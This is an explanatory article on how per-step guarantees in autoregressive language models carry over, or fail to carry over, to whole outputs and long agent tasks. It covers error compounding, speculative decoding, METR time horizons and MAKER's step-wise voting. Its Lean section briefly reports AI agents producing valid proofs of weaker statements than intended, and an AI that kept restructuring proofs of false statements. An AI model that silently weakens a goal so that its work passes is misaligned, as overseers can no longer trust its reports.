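# Per-token guarantees and whole-output properties in autoregressive generation

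## From one token to a whole output

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write text one small piece at a time. Many of the methods for controlling them also work step by step. A filter blocks an invalid next symbol, training reduces the error in predicting the next word, and a permission system approves or refuses an assistant's next action. Users mostly care about the whole result, such as whether the finished program runs or whether an assistant that worked through the night deleted a folder it should have left alone. A guarantee about each step sometimes extends exactly to the whole output, sometimes weakens as the output gets longer, and sometimes doesn't extend at all.

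### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary on the order of ten thousand entries. At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, as input and computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

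For a given prompt, the probability of a complete output of T tokens is a product with one factor per step:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

If a model starts with "Good" half the time, and follows it with "morning" 40% of the time, then it opens with "Good morning" 20% of the time. This is the chain rule of probability, which applies to every distribution over sequences, whether or not they are language.

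Some of the conditional probabilities for individual tokens may be very hard to compute. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a generator that works left to right, with no memory beyond the text itself, has to write the number and then factor it.

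An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its run alternates between actions and tool responses. The chain rule also applies to the probability of a run, with one factor for each action and one for each response. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) similarly describes the run of any program as a sequence of states, each produced by a single action on the previous state.

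A trajectory is a complete output or run. A per-step guarantee holds for each token or action, given its prefix. A trajectory-level property concerns a whole trajectory, the distribution of complete outputs, or several runs together.

### Four kinds of trajectory-level property

Task success means that the run achieves its purpose, as when a traveller with directions reaches the station. Individual steps are a poor guide to task success because the traveller can recover from a wrong turn, or make only legal turns and still end up in the wrong town.

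When a run violates a bad-prefix property, the violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. For example, a cook with an allergic guest must never put peanuts in the pot, and once they are in, nothing the cook does later will help. In *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) states this formally. For every violating run, there is a number k such that every run beginning with the same k steps is also a violation. Computer scientists call this a safety property, a much narrower use of the word than in "AI safety".

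Other properties belong to the distribution of outputs. For example, a die is fair if each face has a one-in-six chance of coming up, so fairness isn't a property of any single throw. Relational properties compare particular runs. For example, a bank should make the same decision on two loan applications that differ only in the surname, and checking this requires reading both decisions.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define it as a property that every partial run can still satisfy with some continuation, so it isn't a bad-prefix property. For example, if a library promises to answer every letter eventually, no finite wait proves the promise broken, because the answer could still come tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Task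 success often splits this way. A program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong result, which is a bad-prefix property, and it eventually stops, which is a liveness property.

A deadline changes how an "eventually" property is classified. If a library promises an answer within 30 days, an empty letterbox at the end of day 30 shows that it broke the promise. Language models have length limits, so "eventually" in practice often means "before the limit". That technically makes the requirement a bad-prefix property, but not a very useful one, because a violation may only become certain at the last token.

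### Four ways to get from a step to the whole

The simplest argument is to multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds. Suppose an output of T steps is good if and only if every step is good, and each step fails independently with probability ε. Then the whole output is good with probability (1 − ε)^T. Researchers disagree about whether errors in long tasks behave this way.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of T steps fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, which is at most Tε if each step fails with probability at most ε. This holds even if the failures are not independent. The sum can exceed the true probability because it counts a run with three failures three times.

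For statements about distributions, the useful quantity is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum. Baptista and colleagues show that the divergence between two distributions over whole outputs therefore equals the sum, over all steps, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, with prefixes drawn from p. In ordinary training, p is the distribution of the training text, so the sum measures how well the model continues that text rather than text it generated itself.

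A figure in nats is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9, the distance between them is 0.3. A distance of 0.05 between two distributions over whole outputs means that no yes-or-no test of an output ("it contains a threat", "it runs past 200 words") can come out "yes" more than five percentage points more often under one than under the other. Pinsker's inequality does the conversion:

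total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The divergence in this form is in nats. Arnon and colleagues measure it in bits, which adds a factor of ln 2 under the square root.

Induction on an invariant, by contrast, involves no probabilities. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. Suppose an agent has €100 to spend, and a guard (a program that can stop an action before it takes effect) allows a purchase only if the remaining balance covers it. The balance starts above zero and no permitted purchase can make it negative, so it never becomes negative. The argument doesn't depend on ε or T, so the guarantee holds for any number of steps.

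Proofs of safety properties rest on this kind of argument, though there are properties that no guard can enforce. An invariant also can't show that anything gets done, since an agent that buys nothing keeps its balance forever. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, point to a well-foundedness argument for liveness, which relies on a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of items left on the shopping list.

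### What the bounds give at a thousand steps

The table shows the result of each argument for two per-step values at a length of a thousand tokens, which is a page or two of text. The per-step value is an error rate in the middle columns and a divergence in nats in the last two.

| Per-step figure | All steps succeed, if independent | All steps succeed, by the union bound | Total KL divergence | Total variation distance, by Pinsker |
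|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | at least 0 | 1 nat | at most 0.71 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.01 nats | at most 0.07 |

For a 1,000-token output with an error rate of 0.001 at every step, the union bound puts the probability of at least one failure at no more than 1, which is true of any probability. No tighter bound is possible without more information, because the same error rate allows very different outcomes. If no two failures occur in the same run, every run contains exactly one failure and none succeeds. If all steps fail together or not at all, 999 runs in 1,000 succeed. Independent failures give a success probability of about 0.37. At an error rate of 0.00001, the two extremes are 0.99 and 0.99999, so whether failures are independent hardly matters. It matters when Tε, the output length times the per-token error rate, is close to or above 1.

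The distance bound of 0.71 is also weak, since it allows an event with a 10% chance under one distribution to have an 81% chance under the other. At 2,000 tokens the total divergence reaches 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a distance of at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. Because of the square root in the inequality, the bound grows only as √T, but making the per-token divergence 100 times smaller makes the bound just 10 times smaller.

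### Checking a proof line by line

Some per-step guarantees carry over fully to the whole output. For example, mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A formal proof is a tree of inferences, and Lean checks each one against a fixed list of rules.

*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* shows how little this takes, using a 234-line checker separate from Lean. To accept a proof of "if A then B", the checker requires the rest of the proof to establish B with A added to the assumptions. To accept a proof by induction, it requires the case of zero and the step from each number to the next. The invariant is that everything accepted so far follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions. If each rule preserves this invariant, the final theorem follows from them too, however long the proof is.

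In Lean, the kernel checks proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the programs that search for proofs don't need to be trusted, because whatever they find has to pass the kernel. A language model can do this searching, and its per-token error rate then affects how often it finds a proof but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

The guarantee covers the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem intended. Lean's documentation includes this caveat about its checks. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), AI agents translated results from mathematical physics into Lean and sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker statements than the ones intended. Some of the statements assumed structure that a proof of the intended theorem has to derive. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways a translation can change a theorem's meaning, including dropped assumptions,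 reversed implications and altered quantifiers.

*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false formal statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI that wrote them. The agent kept reporting gaps in its proofs and restructuring them more aggressively. A human, not the agent, constructed counterexamples and discovered that the statements themselves were wrong.

Lean's comparator tool addresses one version of the problem, in which a proof quietly changes the statement it was supposed to prove. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and comparator replays the submitted proof and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The documentation reserves this check for high-risk cases, and a newer version from Lean lists "unaligned AI" among them. A person still has to make sure that the statement is the right one to prove.

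### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding makes a large model generate text faster while preserving the distribution of its outputs. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same idea in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

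A small draft model writes a few tokens ahead. The large target model then computes next-token distributions for all those positions in one parallel pass, which takes about as long as producing a single token. The algorithm goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts a token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the target's next-token distribution and q is the draft's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q), which includes only tokens that are more probable under p than under q. If it accepts every drafted token, it draws one extra token from the target.

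Suppose the target model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and the draft model does so with probability 0.9. The draft model proposes "yes" 90% of the time, and the algorithm accepts two thirds of those proposals, so the output is "yes" 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "no" the other 10% of the time, and the algorithm always accepts it. The remaining 30% are rejected "yes" proposals. The algorithm always replaces these with "no", because "no" is the only answer that the draft model gives a lower probability than the target does. The output is therefore "no" 40% of the time, which also matches the target. In general, if the target gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q, the algorithm outputs the token with probability min(p, q) by acceptance and p − min(p, q) by replacement, for a total of p.

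Each token therefore has the target's distribution given its prefix, and by the chain rule so does the whole output. The divergence is zero at every step, so the total is zero. This holds for any draft model. A bad one only slows generation, because fewer of its tokens are accepted. The chance of accepting a drafted token is 1 minus the total variation distance between the draft's and target's next-token distributions, or 0.7 in the example. In Leviathan and colleagues' tests on an 11-billion-parameter model, the best draft model sped up translation and summarization by a factor of 2.3 to 3.4. Chen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 2 to 2.5 times on a 70-billion-parameter model.

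According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), a widely used shortcut draws the replacement for a rejected token from p itself, which makes the method approximate. In the yes-or-no example, the shortcut would replace 60% of the rejected tokens with "yes" and raise the overall rate of "yes" from 60% to 78%.

Even the correct rule is exact only in exact arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues claimed equality only "within hardware numerics". *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) explains that a computer processing several tokens in one pass adds numbers in a different order than when it processes one token at a time, so the rounding differs slightly.

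Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, measured how numerical precision affects Orthrus, a system that drafts and verifies within a single model. Its developers call it strictly lossless. The tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and generated at most 128 tokens for each of 1,190 prompts. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, only 45% of the outputs matched the original model's token for token. The rate was 88% for correcting English grammar and 11% for English poetry. With 32-bit numbers, all 1,190 outputs matched.

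Greedy decoding is close to the worst case for extending a per-token guarantee to a whole output, because it puts all the probability on one sequence. If rounding flips a single token, the total variation distance for that prompt goes from 0 to 1, while under ordinary sampling the same rounding should only change the probabilities slightly. Still, the flipped tokens don't seem to have done much harm, since Koziev and colleagues found no systematic drop in scores on the tasks they tested.

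## The claim that errors multiply, tested on long tasks

A well-known argument against language models is also based on multiplying the chances of success at each step. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in a March 2023 slide deck under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that with an error rate of ε per token, the chance that an answer of T tokens is correct is (1 − ε)^T, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at about 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and at about 700 with 0.1%.

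The algebra is undisputed, but people disagree about three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error.

### Dropping the assumptions

If the error rate varies along the text, the chance of a correct answer depends roughly on the sum of the rates. That sum can stay small even for a very long answer, provided that errors become rare fast enough. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that something like this happens in practice. They divide an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which the nearby text largely determines:

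P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε_key)^k · (1 − ε_other)^(T − k)

If k stops growing at some point and the other errors fade away, a longer answer is no riskier than a shorter one. Arbuzov and colleagues support this with a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. But if the share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to T and the decay is exponential again, only slower. The argument depends on k growing more slowly than T, which is a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

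Long answers can also be more likely to be correct if errors aren't independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its prompts and has an error rate of 0.002 per token on the other half. The average rate is 0.001, for which LeCun's formula gives a 37% chance of a correct 1,000-token answer and a 0.005% chance of a correct 10,000-token answer. The true figures are 57% and 50%, because the model makes no errors on the easy prompts. Whenever prompts differ in difficulty like this, using the average error rate underestimates the chance that a long answer is correct.

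Recovery changes the result most. Suppose a run is either on track or off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability ε, and a run that is off track gets back on with probability r. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after T steps is

r/(ε + r) + ε/(ε + r) · (1 − ε − r)^T

If r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. For any r above 0, the second term shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, and the probability levels off at r/(ε + r). The table shows the result for an error rate of 1% per step.

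| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to systems in which a checker, such as Lean's, can reject a bad step and let the language model try again, but does not carry out the fit. Miranda argues that if recovery did explain the data better, the right comparison would be between language models with and without a checker, and the result would not be a reason to abandon autoregressive generation. Majumdar (2026) proves a related result in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. How much error accumulates depends on how strongly distant parts of the output depend on one another, and a perfect checker that intervenes occasionally reduces it.

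The two-state model only describes whether the run is on track at the end. That is enough when the goal is a working program, since a bug the agent has already fixed doesn't affect the result. For a bad-prefix property, such as never deleting a certain folder, r is zero by definition, because no later step can undo a violation.

### Errors that breed errors

The model above also assumes that r stays the same however many mistakes a run already contains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether past mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the language model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

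All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even for the best model in this test, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To separate the effect of the conversation's growing length from that of the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.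 They argue that training teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and that the likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

Making the models bigger solved the length problem. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. Another possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the conversation, so they approach each turn afresh.

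Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on anything older. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some of them early on, until the extra text filled the context window. Taking a majority vote over several answers per turn gave only a small improvement, though later work solved a million-step puzzle by voting on every step.

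LeCun's formula gives the probability that a run contains no errors. Self-conditioning doesn't lower that probability, because it begins only after the first error. If flawless runs are rarer than a constant error rate predicts, the cause must be something that also affects runs that are still error-free, such as length. Self-conditioning makes it harder for a model to recover once it has made an error. At least for models that answer without reasoning first, it therefore weakens the best reply to LeCun, which is that models can recover from their errors.

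It is less clear how often this happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent in a simulated shop kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are judgments about failed runs and lack the controlled comparison of the adding task.

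The same paper also uses LeCun's formula to argue for optimism. If the error rate per step, ε, is constant, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps with success probability s. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length for 50% success from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks small on a short test. When asked for many additions in a single reply, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, couldn't manage more than six steps.

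### The accuracy cliff

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models got a whole answer right as the task grew longer. Each task repeats one simple operation. Models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum physics that follow a short multiplication table. The researchers tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without calculators or other tools.

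A constant, independent error rate would make accuracy fall exponentially with length. On all 19 combinations of model and task, it stayed high for longer than that and then fell faster. Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with this formula:

P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ · T · α^(T − 1))

Here β₀ is the error rate on a one-step task, and α is the factor by which the error rate per step grows with each step added to the task. If α is 1, the formula gives ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The length at which half the answers were fully correct ranged from 7 steps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash replacing letters, to 344, for Gemini 2.5 Pro adding numbers.

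A factor that close to 1 still matters over a hundred steps. If α = 1.01 and half the answers are correct at 100 steps, the formula gives 81% accuracy at 50 steps and 2% at 200, while a constant error rate would give 71% and 25%. Hou and colleagues call the drop an accuracy cliff, which is a bit strong for some of their curves. With a constant error rate and the same 50% accuracy at 100 steps, accuracy would take 200 steps to fall from 80% to 20%. The measured curves, scaled to also reach 50% at 100 steps, fell that far in 61 to 155 steps.

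The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Three other curves that allow the error rate to change fit about as well, and one of them fits best on 14 of the 19 combinations. All four curves give nearly the same halfway length, so that estimate is more trustworthy than α.

The cause of the cliff is also uncertain. Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence one another. The curves rule out errors that are both independent and constant in rate, but independent errors whose rate rises with the length of the task would produce the same shape. Each prompt contained ten problems, so longer problems also meant much longer replies. A model in the paper, borrowed from the physics of magnets, reproduces the cliff only if the influence between any two steps stays equally strong as the task grows. The researchers say the mechanism remains an open question.

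They also tried cutting the task into pieces, which helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its halfway length for Pauli strings rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate were constant, cutting the task shouldn't help, since two halves that each succeed with probability (1 − ε)^(T/2) both succeed with probability (1 − ε)^T. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash made so many mistakes putting the pieces back together that it lost the benefit, unless the scoring ignored an overall factor that the model had to track across the whole string.

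Harder steps can show the same shortfall. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chained competition mathematics problems so that each needed the answer to the one before. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of chains of five. Raising the single-problem rate to the fifth power gives 51%. The gap depended on the problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 69.2% of five-problem chains from the 2024 contest, close to the 72% predicted by the same calculation, but only 29.2% from the 2025 contest, against a predicted 67%. Models often stopped early and left some problems unanswered, which is a different kind of failure from an algebra mistake.

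### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The tasks so far consist of steps that are easy to count. Real software work doesn't come with a step count, so the research organization METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates this time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

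In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a version of LeCun's formula could explain METR's results. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of human working time. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. Under this assumption, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

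People didn't fit the pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard would put their success rate on the 12-hour tasks at 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might combine results from people of different abilities.

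In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents as well. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had changed Ord's mind. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, the shape k. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. When k is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

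| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling hazard therefore implies a higher success rate on long tasks, and a lower one on short tasks, than a constant hazard with the same horizon. The human value also accounts for the puzzling results on 12-hour tasks, since it gives a 22% success rate at eight times the horizon.

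This seems to contradict the accuracy cliff. The curve that fitted best on most of Hou and colleagues' tasks has the same form as the Weibull curve, but with a shape parameter above 1, so the hazard rises with length. The results may differ because an agent writing software can run the program, see that it fails and fix it, while a model replacing letters gets no such feedback.

The fitted hazard could also fall because tasks differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, but not when a failed run went wrong, so the hazard is estimated by comparing tasks of different lengths. If some long tasks are easy for an agent, they keep the success rate up at long durations, as the error-free prompts did in the earlier example. The fitted hazard would then fall even if the agent's hazard were constant throughout each task. Ord raised this possibility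 for the human testers, and it applies to AI agents too.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

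### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Much useful work needs a success rate far above 50%. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. At that ratio, the log-logistic would give about ten minutes.

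The data can't settle this because the two curves nearly coincide on tasks where agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and those tasks provide most of the information. At 99% reliability, failures are so rare that it takes many hundreds of attempts at easy tasks to tell a 1% failure rate from 0.3%. A few tasks with unclear instructions or faulty scoring could hide the difference. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but considers the 99% horizon very uncertain.

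Data on the longest tasks are also limited. After METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. This correction is small compared with a factor of 20, which shows that the middle of the curve is much easier to estimate than the end.

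### Longer horizons and the error rate per token

Horizons have nevertheless grown very quickly. In March 2025 METR found that they were doubling about every seven months, and over the next nine months they grew about sixfold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress remains rapid but is getting harder to measure.

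The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It's also unclear how well the horizons carry over to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

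Even if the exact figures are off, the claim that long outputs are bound to fail is wrong, since by early 2025 the best agent completed about half of the tasks that took a person an hour, which is longer than it takes to write 700 tokens. But we can't infer the error rate per token from a longer horizon. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If a single wrong token always ruined the task, and errors were constant and independent, the agent could make only one error in about 1.4 million tokens. If it can recover, it could make an error every thousand tokens and still end on track half the time, as long as its chance of recovering is also one in a thousand per token. Both agents would have the same success rate, though their error rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Telling them apart requires records of where each run went wrong and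 whether it recovered.

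## A million-step puzzle solved by voting on every step

MAKER, a system that Cognizant's AI Lab built with UT Austin, samples several answers at every step and chooses one by vote before moving on. The voting is meant to keep errors out of the run, so that it doesn't have to recover from them later. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that MAKER solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 dependent moves without an error.

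The puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so MAKER's 20-disk puzzle took 1,048,575. Reasoning models working on their own had failed beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

### One move per call

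MAKER uses a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the earlier history, so old mistakes can't make new ones more likely in the way Sinha and colleagues observed. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, so the interesting result is MAKER's reliability.

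For each move, MAKER accepts the first answer that gets k votes ahead of every other answer. Before counting a vote, it discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format, and samples replacements. The format check rejects any position that doesn't list each of the 20 disks exactly once. In the developers' tests, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones had an error rate on the order of 0.1%.

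The developers first measured several models on a random sample of moves. Small models without built-in reasoning made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but the service hosting it was less reliable, so they used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. The run still took more than three million model calls, since a lead of three requires at least three answers per move.

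### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. Suppose all wrong answers to a given step are identical, which is the worst case for voting because every wrong vote then goes to the same answer.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) · (1 − p)^j. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) · p^j. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has one such mirror image, and one side always wins eventually, so the odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, this is

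P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the votes on different steps are independent, the chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power T.

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is a decimal with more than 4,500 zeros after the point. If the winning move must lead by three votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 steps. The run is slightly longer than that, so the chance is still only about 34%. With a lead of four, the vote fails about once in 96 million steps and the chance rises to about 99%. At an error rate of one in a thousand, which is nearer to what the developers measured, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance.

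Each extra vote of lead divides the failure rate by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example. A run 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, if δ is the acceptable chance of failure for the whole run, the required lead is about ln(T/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)), so it grows with the logarithm of T. The table gives the smallest lead for a 90% chance of a flawless run.

| Chance that one answer is right | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps | 1 billion steps |
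|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 229 | 403 | 575 |
| 0.6 | 23 | 40 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1). At p = 0.99 that is barely more than k, but at p = 0.51 a million-step run would need about 20,000 votes per step.

The formula also explains why MAKER gives each call only one move. If each call made 100 moves and votes were on the whole block, two answers would agree only if all 100 moves matched. At p = 0.99, only 37% of blocks would be fully correct. That share shrinks exponentially as blocks get longer, and the computation needed for voting grows accordingly.

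### What the result depends on

MAKER's prompts contained the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Many tasks don't come with a known way of splitting them into small steps. In a smaller experiment, models proposed ways to split long multiplications and voted on the proposals as well. They solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones, but splitting a multiplication is much simpler than planning a software project.

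The position also has to be small enough to hand over in full. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a chain of agents in which each handoff can lose information and cause a failure. In a million-step run, the failure rates per handoff and per vote both have to be around one in a million or lower. If handoffs caused a failure once in 100,000 steps, the run would succeed about 0.003% of the time even with perfect voting. The position of twenty disks on three pegs fits in a short list, so MAKER loses essentially nothing when handing it over. A summary of a long negotiation would probably lose far more.

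In Anchan and Sen's model, one step per agent may be too few when handoffs lose information. Their experiment showed that splitting a task can still help in that case, though it didn't test whether one step per agent is too few. Some transactions in the experiment's ledgers canceled an earlier one and identified it only by number, so an agent needed either the old entries or a good note from the previous agent. On ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, a chain of agents that each handled five transactions beat a single agent that handled the whole ledger.

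The formula also assumes that the votes on a step are independent and that p is above one half at every step. These conditions are closely connected, because answers that seem to fail together may be independent draws on a question where the model's success rate is low. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from one small model to each of 500 mathematics problems, repeated over five sessions. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, but success rates differed greatly between problems.

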